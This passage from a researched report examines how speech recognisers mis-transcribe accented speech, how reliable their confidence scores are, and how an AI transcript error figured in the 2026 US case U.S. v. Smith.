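Two words that sound distinct in a speaker's own accent can be almost identical to a recogniser trained mostly on other accents. Harrington (2023), in *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews*, examined such errors vowel by vowel. The study ran 32 short utterances from mock police interviews through the transcription services of Amazon, Google and Rev. Half came from two speakers of Standard Southern British English and half from two speakers of West Yorkshire English.

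"Staff" has a long vowel in southern English, as in "father", but a short one in West Yorkshire, as in "trap". A recogniser set up for the southern vowel has no good match for the Yorkshire pronunciation. The closest southern word is "stuff", and Amazon's service transcribed it as that. Other errors arose in the same way.

| Word the speaker used | Word in the transcript | Service | Feature of the Yorkshire pronunciation |
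|---|---|---|---|
| staff | stuff | Amazon | Short vowel in place of the southern long one |
| bus | books | Rev | Same vowel as in "books" |
| muddy | moody | Amazon | Rounded vowel, closer to "moody" |
| haircut | airport | Amazon | No "h", and a rounded vowel in "cut" |

These errors also depend on the neighbouring sounds. The other Yorkshire speaker pronounced "staff" in nearly the same way, but at the start of a phrase, and all three services transcribed it correctly. In the failed case, the word came straight after "with", which the speaker ended with a catch in the throat instead of a "th". Rev and Google ran the two words together and wrote "waste" and "Wigston". A reader therefore can't assume that a recogniser got a word right in one place because it got it right in another.

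Some errors had no basis in the sound. One Yorkshire speaker said "did have a sack of potatoes in front", omitting the subject, as people often do in conversation. Rev's service inserted "I" and Google's inserted "you". Another utterance, "Uh can get a bit inebriated", became "You can get a bit inebriated". The language prior favours adding a subject because standard written English requires one, and the result is over-corrected grammar. In a police interview, this could attribute an action to the wrong person.

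Harrington found no statistically significant difference in WER between the two accents, probably because there were only two speakers of each and they varied a good deal. However, the kinds of error differed. In studio-quality recordings, an average of 55.6% of the errors in southern speech were missing words, most of them short function words or fillers. In Yorkshire speech, an average of 62.5% were substitutions, mostly of content words such as nouns and verbs. Amazon's service made 16 substitutions for the southern speakers and 33 for the Yorkshire speakers. A wrong noun can change what a suspect appears to have said, so two transcripts with a similar WER can carry very different risks. Harrington ran the services in 2021 and 2022, and their current versions may make fewer errors.

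Serditova and Tang (2026), in a larger study called *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, used recorded conversations with people from the Newcastle area. They tried four recognisers and kept the most accurate, a Rev model set to UK English, which still had an average WER of 31.95%. After setting aside errors caused by noise or overlapping speech, they classified more than 3,000 errors from a sample of the transcripts. Pronunciation caused most of these dialect-related errors, and local vocabulary and grammar caused the rest. Men had more errors than women, and the youngest and oldest speakers had more than those in between.

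In a dispute, the number of errors a reader would fail to notice matters most. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, in *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, counted these errors for 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who speak Punjabi English. They used CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper built for verbatim transcripts, on up to five minutes of interview from each man. The error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were substitutions. They judged that in 32.4% of the substitutions, the wrong word changed the meaning but still made sense in context.

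Multiplying these figures gives 0.103 × 0.60 × 0.324 = 0.02. About two words in every hundred were errors that changed the meaning but still read naturally, or about eight on a 400-word page. Of these errors, 63.4% also sounded similar to the word the speaker had used, so even someone following along with the audio might miss them. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many of the errors were due to accent. But the rate matters more than its cause to a reader deciding whether to trust a transcript of such a speaker.

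### Error rates by accent

The LLM in the newest recognisers learned its language prior largely from standard written English, so it might favour speakers whose English is closest to that standard. Ginjala and colleagues tested this with nine recognisers and about 43,000 recordings. About 16,400 came from Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud and report their own accents. The other 26,470 came from Fair-Speech, in which people in the United States read from a shared set of prompts.

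The table gives WER on Common Voice for seven of the nine. The last column is the insertion rate on Indian-accented speech (inserted words as a percentage of words spoken).

| Recogniser | Decoder | US | England | Canadian | African | Indian | Insertions, Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | CTC | 16.4% | 16.5% | 11.8% | 23.3% | 25.2% | 1.79% |
| Whisper small | Purpose-built | 11.5% | 13.1% | 6.3% | 20.3% | 17.6% | 3.22% |
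| Whisper medium | Purpose-built | 8.8% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 1.53% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Purpose-built | 7.5% | 7.7% | 3.6% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 9.62% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | LLM | 5.8% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 0.68% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | LLM | 5.8% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 0.72% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | LLM | 10.6% | 9.4% | 4.3% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 3.07% |

Every recogniser did worst on Indian and African accents. Two of the three recognisers with LLM decoders in the table had the lowest error rates on both, so these results don't support the fear about such decoders. Oddly, Whisper large-v3 did worse on Indian accents than Whisper small, a model about a sixth of its size, because of its 9.62% insertion rate. None of the five recognisers with LLM decoders had an insertion rate above 3.1% on the same recordings.

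The larger Whisper model was better at identifying the words Indian speakers used. Substitutions fell from 12.92% of words with the small model to 9.99% with medium and 8.32% with large-v3. The increase in errors came from 495 inserted words across 511 recordings, 91% of which were repetition loops or function words. In one recording, a sentence about an officer named Boyd became "the 1st day of the 1st day of", repeated over and over.

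A single loop can run to the 440-token limit, so a handful of recordings could account for most of the 495 insertions. The wide 95% confidence interval around the 19.0% figure, from 9.5% to 43.5%, is consistent with this. The figure is therefore a poor guide to a typical Indian speaker's transcript, since most are probably better than it suggests and a few are far worse. Ginjala and colleagues also set the decoder to always choose the most probable token, which rules out Whisper's usual retries of doubtful passages. A product that keeps the retries may produce fewer loops.

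Loops are obvious to a reader. A less frequent error in the same recordings is harder to notice, which makes it more dangerous in a dispute. One speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper large-v3 wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The transcript has a similar rhythm and some of the same sounds, but it replaces an odd remark with a commonplace one, so a reader would not suspect an error.

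Ginjala and colleagues trace some of the differences among LLM decoders to how much the encoder compresses the audio. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B compresses it only slightly, and its WER on the hardest accent was 1.8 times its WER on the easiest. The ratio was 3.3 for Granite-Speech-2B, which is similar in size but compresses the audio heavily. Compression may discard the fine phonetic detail that distinguishes one accent's vowels from another's. However, the two models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't establish that compression caused the difference.

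### Racial gaps and how to measure them

All nine recognisers had a higher word error rate (WER) for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups in Fair-Speech. Because everyone read from the same prompts, differences in vocabulary can't explain this. The table compares Black and White speakers in two ways, and the last column divides the highest WER among the seven groups by the lowest.

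| Recogniser | White | Black | Gap in points | Black ÷ White | Highest ÷ lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Whisper medium | 9.8% | 12.4% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
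| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Ginjala and colleagues conclude from the ratios in the last column that LLM decoders do not widen racial gaps. Granite-Speech-8B has the smallest ratio apart from wav2vec2, which is nearly equal across groups because it does badly for everyone. But the ratio compares the worst-served group with the best-served one, which for Whisper large-v3 was Asian speakers, with a WER of 3.3%. It is therefore a poor measure of the gap between Black and White speakers. Whisper large-v3 had almost no gap between those two groups, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and Canary-Qwen had large ones, so the conclusion holds for the spread across all seven groups but not for this pair.

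Qwen3-ASR-1.7B also made fewer errors on Black speakers than any other recogniser in the study, even though its ratio of errors on Black speakers to errors on White speakers was among the largest. This can happen because a ratio grows whenever the smaller number shrinks by a larger proportion than the larger one. Suppose an old recogniser makes 20 errors per hundred words for one group and 10 for another, and a new one makes 8 and 2. The new recogniser is better for both groups and narrows the gap from 10 points to 6, but the ratio doubles from 2 to 4.

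A reader judging a transcript of one person speaking needs only the error rate for people who speak like that person. If the transcript records an argument between two people, the ratio between their groups' error rates matters too. At the rates in the table, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B would make about three times as many errors in a Black speaker's words as in the same number of words from a White speaker. A reader who trusts the transcript equally for both speakers would then be misled mainly about what the Black speaker said.

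### What silence and noise do to the gaps

Published error rates usually describe continuous speech in fairly good recordings. Ginjala and colleagues also inserted silence at a random point in each recording, equal to 25%, 50% or 75% of its length. At 25%, Whisper small's word error rate rose to 4.2 times its original level on African accents but barely changed on Canadian accents. The ratio of the error rate on the hardest accent to that on the easiest rose from 3.2 to 15.0.

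The evidence for that striking number is weak, because the African group had only 51 recordings and the effect almost disappeared when the researchers inserted more silence. A few repetition loops could have caused the effect.

Results for Whisper large-v3 suggest that silence can change which group of speakers has the higher error rate. With 75% silence, its WER rose from 7.7% to 30.4% on speakers from England but fell from 19.2% to 14.5% on Indian speakers. Added words explain nearly all of the increase for speakers from England, whose insertion rate rose from 0.8% to 22.1%. Silence left Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen largely unaffected. Noise affected Qwen3-ASR-1.7B more predictably. Moderate background noise raised its WER on Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its WER on Canadian accents stayed low. A group's error rate on clean recordings therefore doesn't reliably predict its error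 rate on recordings with long pauses or background noise.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

Recognisers have improved a great deal on standard tests since 2021, but *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) still found gaps between accents. It tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set it compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average WER. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap in WER ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*.

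The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one, the best system for Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap for Irish English began to grow again with the most recent releases.

This doesn't prove that the other six gaps stayed the same. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be significant, so the test could easily miss a slow decline. Picking the worst accent in each set also makes a large gap more likely. The study's second result doesn't depend on a steady trend. Newer systems were sometimes much worse than older ones on particular accents, and the losses were usually larger for minority accents than for standard ones. The most extreme case was MMS, a Meta system designed to cover more than 1,000 languages. On one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan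 language, its WER was 65 points higher than that of the system released before it.

Metzger and colleagues attribute this to how developers test their systems. Of the 61 evaluations they examined in the systems' technical reports, all included mainstream American English, but only 12 accounted for accent diversity. Developers will therefore notice at once if a change worsens performance on American speech, but they can miss the same problem with other accents. An update to a transcription app may improve its advertised accuracy and still make it worse for users with those accents.

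More recent systems do better, but the gap persists. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a study from the voice technology company Hume AI, tested 40 recognisers on English in 23 accents. Among the ten best, WER was between 4.38% and 6.96% for native speakers and between 6.58% and 12.96% for second-language varieties such as Indian and Nigerian English, or roughly 1.5 to 2 times as high. The ratio is close to CARB's 1.4 to 2.3 for heavy accents, although the two studies used different recordings and grouped speakers differently. The gap between native and non-native speakers also differed by product, at 2.15 percentage points for ElevenLabs Scribe and 8.04 for AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro. The study used only ten clips per accent, too few to rank recognisers for any one accent.

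### What average accuracy says about one disputed phrase

Suppose the user in the museum case adds that the transcription app is 95% accurate, citing the developer's published WER of 5%. That average doesn't establish that "spices" has a 95% chance of being right, for several reasons.

The published figure may overstate accuracy on new recordings, because a low WER on a familiar test set can partly reflect memorised answers. VoxPopuli, a common test set of speeches from the European Parliament, contains some wrong reference transcripts. Ayllon and colleagues found that some recognisers reproduce these errors even though the audio contains different words. They also tested whether recognisers would write names and numbers that had been silenced in the recordings, and whether recognisers matched the spelling conventions of a particular test set. Most of the 11 models they examined showed signs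 of tuning to the test on at least one of these measures. In extreme cases, a recogniser transcribed a sentence correctly in a generic synthetic voice but reproduced the faulty reference when the voice resembled the original speaker's.

Individual speakers also differ from the average for their group. Harrington cites a study in which the WER of Amazon's service ranged from 11% to 33% across speakers matched for age, accent and education. A recogniser with a WER of, say, 20% on a given accent may therefore do much better or worse on one person with that accent.

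Errors are also more common on some words than on others. In *Beyond WER*, Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026) measured how often recognisers got names right in conversations with English learners from India, Indonesia and Latin America.

| Recogniser | WER across the three regions | Names transcribed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet (110M) | 13–21% | 54–55% |
| Whisper | 10–16% | 77–79% |

For Indian speakers, Parakeet missed nearly half of the names, even though a WER of 13% suggests that about seven words in eight are right. Some of these misses are only misspellings, since the researchers required an exact match and took most of their reference transcripts from Google's Gemini model. Even so, the overall WER shouldn't be used to settle a dispute over who someone mentioned. The researchers, who work for a company that makes a language-learning app, raised the share of correct names to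 between 80% and 85% by training a different model on speech from each region. Much of the problem therefore comes from training data, and a general-purpose app may not use a model trained on such speech.

The largest difficulty is that a recogniser can have excellent average accuracy and still fail regularly on unexpected words that have a more likely near-homophone. In the invented table, a recogniser with 80% overall accuracy got every "species" wrong. The average can be high despite these errors because it also includes the far more common cases in which the speaker said the expected word.

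A low WER on similar speakers and recordings makes it likely that most of the transcript is right, that the talk was about traders, and that they came home with forty new things of some kind. It would also count against a rival wording that sounded nothing like the line in the transcript. WER is least informative when both wordings sound alike and one fits the sentence better, because the recogniser may then write the better-fitting word whichever one the speaker said. To use an accuracy figure for that choice, the user would need to know how often the recogniser writes "spices" when someone with the speaker's accent says "species" in a similar sentence, which a published WER does not show.

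## What a recogniser's confidence score does and does not show

Suppose the user in the museum case finds a setting in the transcription app that shows a confidence score for each word, and "spices" scores 92%. The user can conclude that the word has a 92% chance of being right only if the app's scores are well calibrated for this kind of word and this kind of speaker.

### From token probabilities to a score for a word

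At each step, the decoder assigns a number called a logit to every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Many words take more than one token, so the software has to combine the tokens' probabilities into one score. Suppose a recogniser writes "species" as two tokens, "spec" with probability 0.55 and "ies" with probability 0.97. The mean is 0.76, the minimum 0.55 and the product 0.53. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, take the mean. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, got better results from the minimum. Two apps could therefore show 76% and 55% for the same word even if their decoders computed identical probabilities.

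The score measures the decoder's confidence in one spelling of the audio. *Pisets* (Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that Whisper can write "cat" with or without a capital letter, and as one token or two, so the probability of the spoken word is split between several sequences. A low score may reflect doubt about a capital letter, while a high one means that this spelling had few likely alternatives, given the audio and the preceding words. Neither score shows whether what the speaker said is true.

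The way recognisers search for the best transcript also distorts the scores. Many use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and finally picks the one with the highest total probability. That transcript can contain a token that ranked second at its step. Such a token can't score above 50%, because the token ranked above it has at least as much probability. This limit applies even if the rest of the sentence shows that the second-ranked token was right. Jia and Van hamme found that this makes the scores of many correct tokens too low.

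A word that the recogniser leaves out has no score. If it drops the "not" from "I did not sign the lease", every remaining word may have a high score, and nothing shows that a word is missing.

Most transcripts that people paste into an argument have no confidence scores. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) describes the score as an "additional output" of the recogniser. It is separate from the text, so copying only the text omits it.

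### Calculating calibration error

To check calibration, researchers sort a recogniser's words into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of words that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). If bin b contains n_b of the N words:

ECE = sum over all bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

The table works this out for an invented transcript of 1,000 words.

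| Confidence | Words | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Gap × share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 800 | 760 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 120 | 78 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Below 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.042, which is small mainly because four-fifths of the words are in the top bin. A word with a score of 0.80 has only a 65% chance of being right. Researchers therefore sometimes also report the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin (here 0.15).

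Jia and Van hamme tested a small recogniser that they had trained on audiobooks. On new audiobook recordings, its word scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.67% and a maximum calibration error of 17.91%. On sentences that American volunteers had recorded for Common Voice, the ECE was 23.84% and the maximum was 47.21%. The recogniser got nearly half of the Common Voice words wrong, so it was far weaker than a current app, and the exact figures don't apply to current apps. But good calibration on one kind of recording doesn't guarantee good calibration on another.

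### A calibrated score for an unexpected word

Even perfect calibration is a property of a whole set of words. An example is the 100 invented speakers from the discussion of over-correction, of whom 80 said "spices" and 20 said "species". The language prior favoured "spices" by four to one, and the sound in each recording favoured one of the two words by three to one.

If the sound favours "spices", the combined odds are 12 to 1, which gives a score of 92%. If the sound favours "species", the odds for "spices" are 4 to 3, or 57%. The recogniser writes "spices" in both cases.

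| Score for "spices" | Transcripts | Speaker said "spices" | Speaker said "species" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 65 | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| 57% | 35 | 20 | 15 | 57% |

Accuracy equals confidence in both rows, so the expected calibration error is zero. Yet for five of the 20 people who said "species", the recogniser output a different word with 92% confidence.

The score is also less reliable once someone disputes the word, because people are more likely to dispute a transcript that is wrong. Suppose everyone who said "species" objects to the transcript "spices", and so does one in ten of those who did say "spices", because they misremember. Among 65 such transcripts with a score of 92%, that makes five justified objections and six mistaken ones. The disputed word is then right only 55% of the time, although the scores are perfectly calibrated across all speakers.

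The scores are still useful here. Three-quarters of the errors have the lower score, so a person with time to check only some of the recordings should start with the lower-scoring ones.

### Telling right words from wrong ones

The calibration of confidence scores is separate from their usefulness for finding errors. A recogniser that gave every word a score of 90% and was right 90% of the time would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its wrong words would have the same score as its right ones.

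Researchers measure how well scores separate right words from wrong ones by choosing a cut-off and accepting every word that scores above it. In the 1,000-word table, a cut-off of 0.9 accepts 40 of the 122 wrong words (33%) and rejects 118 of the 878 right ones (13%). Raising the cut-off accepts fewer wrong words but rejects more right ones. The equal error rate is the value at which the two percentages meet. It is 0% for perfect separation and 50% for random guessing.

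A confidence score with an equal error rate of 25% provides some information about where a transcript is wrong, but not enough to settle an argument about one word. Suppose a transcript of 1,000 words contains 40 errors. At the cut-off where the two error rates are equal, the software flags 30 of the wrong words and 240 of the right ones, so only one flag in nine marks an actual error. The 730 unflagged words still contain ten errors, a rate of 1.4%, compared with 4% for the whole transcript.

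Improving the calibration of confidence scores can make them slightly worse at separating right words from wrong ones. Jia and Van hamme trained a tiny network to produce better scores from the ranks and probabilities in the beam search. On audiobooks, it cut the word-level expected calibration error from 1.67% to 0.35%, but the chance that a randomly chosen right word would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 93.1% to 89.9%. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), calibrating a recogniser also reduced the difference between the scores of right and wrong words.

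### Whisper's scores in noise

Huo and colleagues measured both properties for the English-only version of Whisper medium. They took 400 sentences from a standard hearing test and mixed each one, at 29 levels, with noise that had the spectrum and rhythm of speech but contained no words. The levels ran in one-decibel steps from +10 decibels, where the speech had ten times the energy of the noise, to −18 decibels, where the noise had about 63 times the energy of the speech.

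The equal error rate was around 25% even in the mildest noise, and it rose as the noise increased. Calibration was less affected by noise. Whisper's word error rate began to climb steeply below 0 decibels, but its expected calibration error stayed fairly stable until somewhere between −5 and −10 decibels, so in moderate noise its confidence fell roughly in line with its accuracy.

In heavier noise, the confidence score was no longer a reliable sign that a token was correct. Between −18 and −5 decibels, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong and had a confidence above 0.7. Huo and colleagues call such tokens overconfident.

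The proposed remedy was selective temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number T before the softmax step. A T greater than one brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. With T = 2 and two candidates, a 77% score for "spices" would drop to 65%, and the recogniser would still write "spices". In the selective version, a small classifier first picks out the tokens that are probably overconfident, using features such as the token's lead over the second-placed token and a summary of the first three seconds of sound. A second network then chooses a T for each of those tokens and leaves the rest unchanged.

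Across the noisy range, this cut the ECE from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of overconfident tokens from 11.1% to 6.6%. The equal error rate fell only slightly, from 28.8% to 27.8%. The results are less favourable when broken down by noise level.

| Speech relative to noise | ECE before | ECE after | Overconfident tokens before | Overconfident tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
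| 0 to +5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

Between −5 and +5 decibels, the remedy made calibration worse, and in the lower half of that range the ECE doubled. Huo and colleagues call this mild degradation. It probably happened because they trained the remedy only on heavy noise, but a recording from a busy café or a crowded hall could easily fall in this range.

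The headline ECE of 0.036 is also lower than the ECE in any of the three rows it covers. This is possible because, when recordings are pooled, scores in a bin that are too high at one noise level can offset scores that are too low at another. A single recording has a single noise level, so the rows are a better guide to it than the total.

These results don't cover hallucinated text in general, because Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations before measuring confidence. They identified these by signs such as a low average probability or a high no-speech estimate. Some high-confidence hallucinations may have remained in the data, but the study doesn't report on them separately.

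### Scores from commercial services

Kuhn and colleagues tested Whisper and eight commercial services on 90 three-minute English recordings. For each transcript, they found the confidence cut-off that best separated wrong words from right ones.

| Recogniser | WER | Average confidence | Best cut-off | Flagged words that were wrong | Wrong words that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 52% | 56% |
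| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 0.55 | 46% | 36% |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | 0.81 | 55% | 59% |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 41% | 50% |
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 52% | 60% |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 49% | 64% |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 49% | 50% |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 54% | 41% |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 0.70 | 48% | 54% |

About half of the flags were false alarms, and the flags missed about half of the errors. Even these figures are optimistic, because they rely on the best cut-off for a transcript, which can't be found without knowing which of its words are wrong.

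The cut-offs also show why scores from different products aren't comparable. A word with a score of 0.90 would easily pass AssemblyAI's average cut-off but fail Google's. Soniox's *Confidence scores in speech recognition* (2026), a page from a company that sells transcription, also warns against comparing scores across products. It recommends using scores to decide which words to review first, and advises against using them to prove that a word is correct.

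Confidence scores are more informative about whole recordings than about single words. In Kuhn and colleagues' study, transcripts with a higher average confidence had fewer errors for all nine recognisers, and the correlation was strong for several of them. *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025) found that Whisper's confidence, averaged over a whole file, rose almost linearly with transcript quality across ten sets of Swiss German recordings. A low average is therefore a good reason to distrust a transcript as a whole, but a high average is much weaker evidence that any particular word in it is correct.

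Kuhn and colleagues also tested whether people could use the scores. They asked 36 German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts while listening to the audio only once. Participants removed 47% of the errors with no underlining, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of the words, and 45% when it underlined 13% to 21%. In the sparser version, people were more likely to edit a word if it was underlined, but this didn't improve the result. People who can replay a disputed passage might benefit more.

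### Better ways to find doubtful words

Aggarwal and colleagues trained a copy of Whisper to score transcripts. They replaced the last layer of the copy's decoder so that it produces a single number for each token instead of a probability for every possible next token. The copy takes the audio and a finished transcript as input. They trained it on about 1,700 hours of Common Voice recordings, with each word labelled right or wrong.

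The table compares scores from the large version of this model with Whisper's ordinary softmax scores. Each figure is the chance that a right word scores higher than a wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Recordings | Softmax scores | Whisper trained to score words |
|---|---|---|
| Clear audiobooks | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| Dinner-party conversation | 69.4% | 89.8% |
| European Parliament speeches | 73.6% | 77.3% |

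The improvement on dinner-party recordings is impressive because the model had trained on people reading sentences aloud. The small improvement on parliamentary speeches may partly reflect faulty reference transcripts in that test set. The large model's scores for another company's transcripts were also better than that company's own scores (93.8% against 86.2%), so in principle someone could use the model to check a transcript that came without scores, if the audio still exists.

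Aggarwal and colleagues don't report the ECE of the new scores, so it isn't clear whether words this model scores at 90% are correct 90% of the time. They also left the encoder unchanged, so if Whisper's encoder loses the detail that distinguishes a Yorkshire "staff" from a southern "stuff", the copy can't recover it.

Bondarenko and colleagues tried marking the words on which two recognisers, wav2vec2 and Whisper, disagreed. Their system already ran wav2vec2 to find the segments with speech before Whisper transcribed them, so a second transcript required no extra computation. They also reran Whisper on the audio stretched by a third and marked the words that changed. On seven Russian lectures, neither method reliably beat Whisper's own token probabilities.

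In these tests, marking about 5% of the words caught 35% of the errors, not counting missing words. That is seven times better than marking words at random, but it leaves almost two-thirds of the errors unmarked. Disagreement has a practical advantage over a score because the software can print both versions side by side. A reader who sees "spices" next to "species" knows what to listen for, whereas a score of 57% doesn't identify the alternative word.

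Agreement can also help select reliable passages. In *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept only sentences that two versions of Whisper transcribed identically and in which an LLM detected no oddities. At least 97% of these were correct, but they made up only 21% of the English dialogue and 40.5% of the Dutch. The method is least suitable for surprising remarks, because the LLM may reject them even when the transcript is right.

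### Where calibration evidence is missing

No published study appears to report calibration error separately by accent. Jia and Van hamme used only American speakers from Common Voice, and Huo and colleagues varied the noise rather than the speaker. The closest evidence compares languages rather than accents. *Beyond WER: Probing Whisper's Sub-token Decoder Across Diverse Language Resource Levels* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) found that Whisper was less confident in languages with less training data, where it also ranked the correct token first less often. Confidence therefore fell along with accuracy, but the result doesn't show whether it fell far enough to match.

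The same may or may not be true of accents. When a Yorkshire speaker's "staff" closely matches the southern "stuff", the decoder might give the wrong word a high score. An ECE calculated across all speakers could hide this, just as pooling noise levels hid errors in Huo and colleagues' results.

Indirect evidence suggests that confidence scores are a poor warning of hallucinated text. Aparin and colleagues say that Whisper often produces such text with high confidence. Jasiński and colleagues trained a classifier on three values that Whisper computes while transcribing: the average log probability, the no-speech estimate and a measure of repetitiveness. Its F1 score for detecting hallucinated text was 23.6%, lower than the 37.7% they got from signs in the text. Soniox also states that hallucinated words have ordinary-looking confidence scores, but gives no data.

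None of these sources gives a calibration error for hallucinated text, although it would be easy to calculate for recordings without speech. Every word the recogniser outputs for such a recording is wrong, so accuracy is zero and the ECE equals the average confidence. In the invented example where a hum was transcribed as "Thank you for watching", the four words had probabilities of 30%, 95%, 60% and 90%, which gives an ECE of 69%.

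Calibration figures for the commercial services of 2026 also seem to be missing. Kuhn and colleagues didn't calculate an ECE when they published their results in March 2025, and providers have since had time to replace their models. More recent comparisons concentrate on the text. *mu-bench* (2026), for example, graded transcripts from six commercial services by whether the errors changed the meaning. The published calibration errors come from Whisper and small experimental models, so they can't show whether a 92% confidence score from a recogniser with an LLM decoder is any more reliable.

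## Automatic transcripts in legal disputes

In the summer of 2026, judges in three North American cases dealt with errors in transcripts that software produced, or seems to have produced.

### One word in *U.S. v. Smith*

On 1 August 2025, two detectives from Taylor, Michigan, interviewed a man named Smith, whom police had arrested the day before. He faces charges of sexually exploiting children and possessing child pornography. According to eDiscovery Today, a blog on electronic evidence that quotes the court's order at length, the detectives gave Smith a printed copy of his Miranda rights, which include the right to have a lawyer present during questioning. Smith initialled each right, and a detective began to read them aloud.

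The government later gave the defence and the court an AI-generated transcript of the interview. In it, Smith says, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg, of the federal court for eastern Michigan, also listened to the recording. In a footnote to his order of 15 June 2026, he wrote that the transcript was wrong and that Smith had clearly asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

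Under US law, these two sentences can have opposite consequences. If a suspect clearly asks for a lawyer, the police must stop questioning him. If they continue, prosecutors generally can't use his answers to prove their case. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Davis v. United States* (1994), an ambiguous mention of a lawyer is not enough; a reasonable officer in the circumstances must have understood the suspect to be asking for one. It would have been hard to call "I need to have an attorney here" ambiguous, but a suspect who asks whether he needs a lawyer has not asked for one. Berg found that Smith had not clearly invoked the right and had knowingly waived it, and he refused to suppress the statements.

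The error is tiny by the usual measure, word error rate (WER). Seven of the eight words in the sentence are right, and if the interview ran to 10,000 words and the transcript had no other mistake, its WER would be 0.01%. The sentence still read naturally with the wrong word, so a reader without the audio would have had no reason to doubt it. The error favoured the defendant, although the government had supplied the transcript.

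Berg's correction rests on his own hearing. Priming, the tendency to hear words one has just read, can't explain why he heard "Do", because the transcript would have primed him to hear "But".

Patrice (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, accepts that the software made a mistake but argues that the state of the law is a bigger one. Patrice argues that courts have made the right to a lawyer very hard for ordinary people to invoke, because they discount almost anything short of a perfectly phrased demand. If the law were more generous, the difference between "But" and "Do" might not have mattered. As long as the *Davis* test stands, however, courts need the exact words, and Patrice suggests that having a court reporter review such recordings could save judges a lot of time.

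### Why the recording outranks the transcript

According to Berg's footnote, no court reporter had verified the transcript, and the government had provided it "for convenience in following the audio recording". The recording would also have prevailed if the two had conflicted on any other line.

In US federal courts, Rule 1002 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party who wants to prove what a recording contains to produce the recording. A copy of the file is normally enough. Other evidence is allowed in some cases, for instance when the original no longer exists and the party offering the other evidence did not destroy the original in bad faith. A detective who was in the room can also testify to what he heard, because he would be describing the conversation rather than the recording.

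The same principle applies in England and Wales. Lauren Harrington, the phonetician whose study of Yorkshire speech was discussed earlier, sent written evidence to a House of Lords committee examining transcripts in criminal trials. Her submission, *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*, describes the recording as the primary evidence and the transcript as an aid to the jury.

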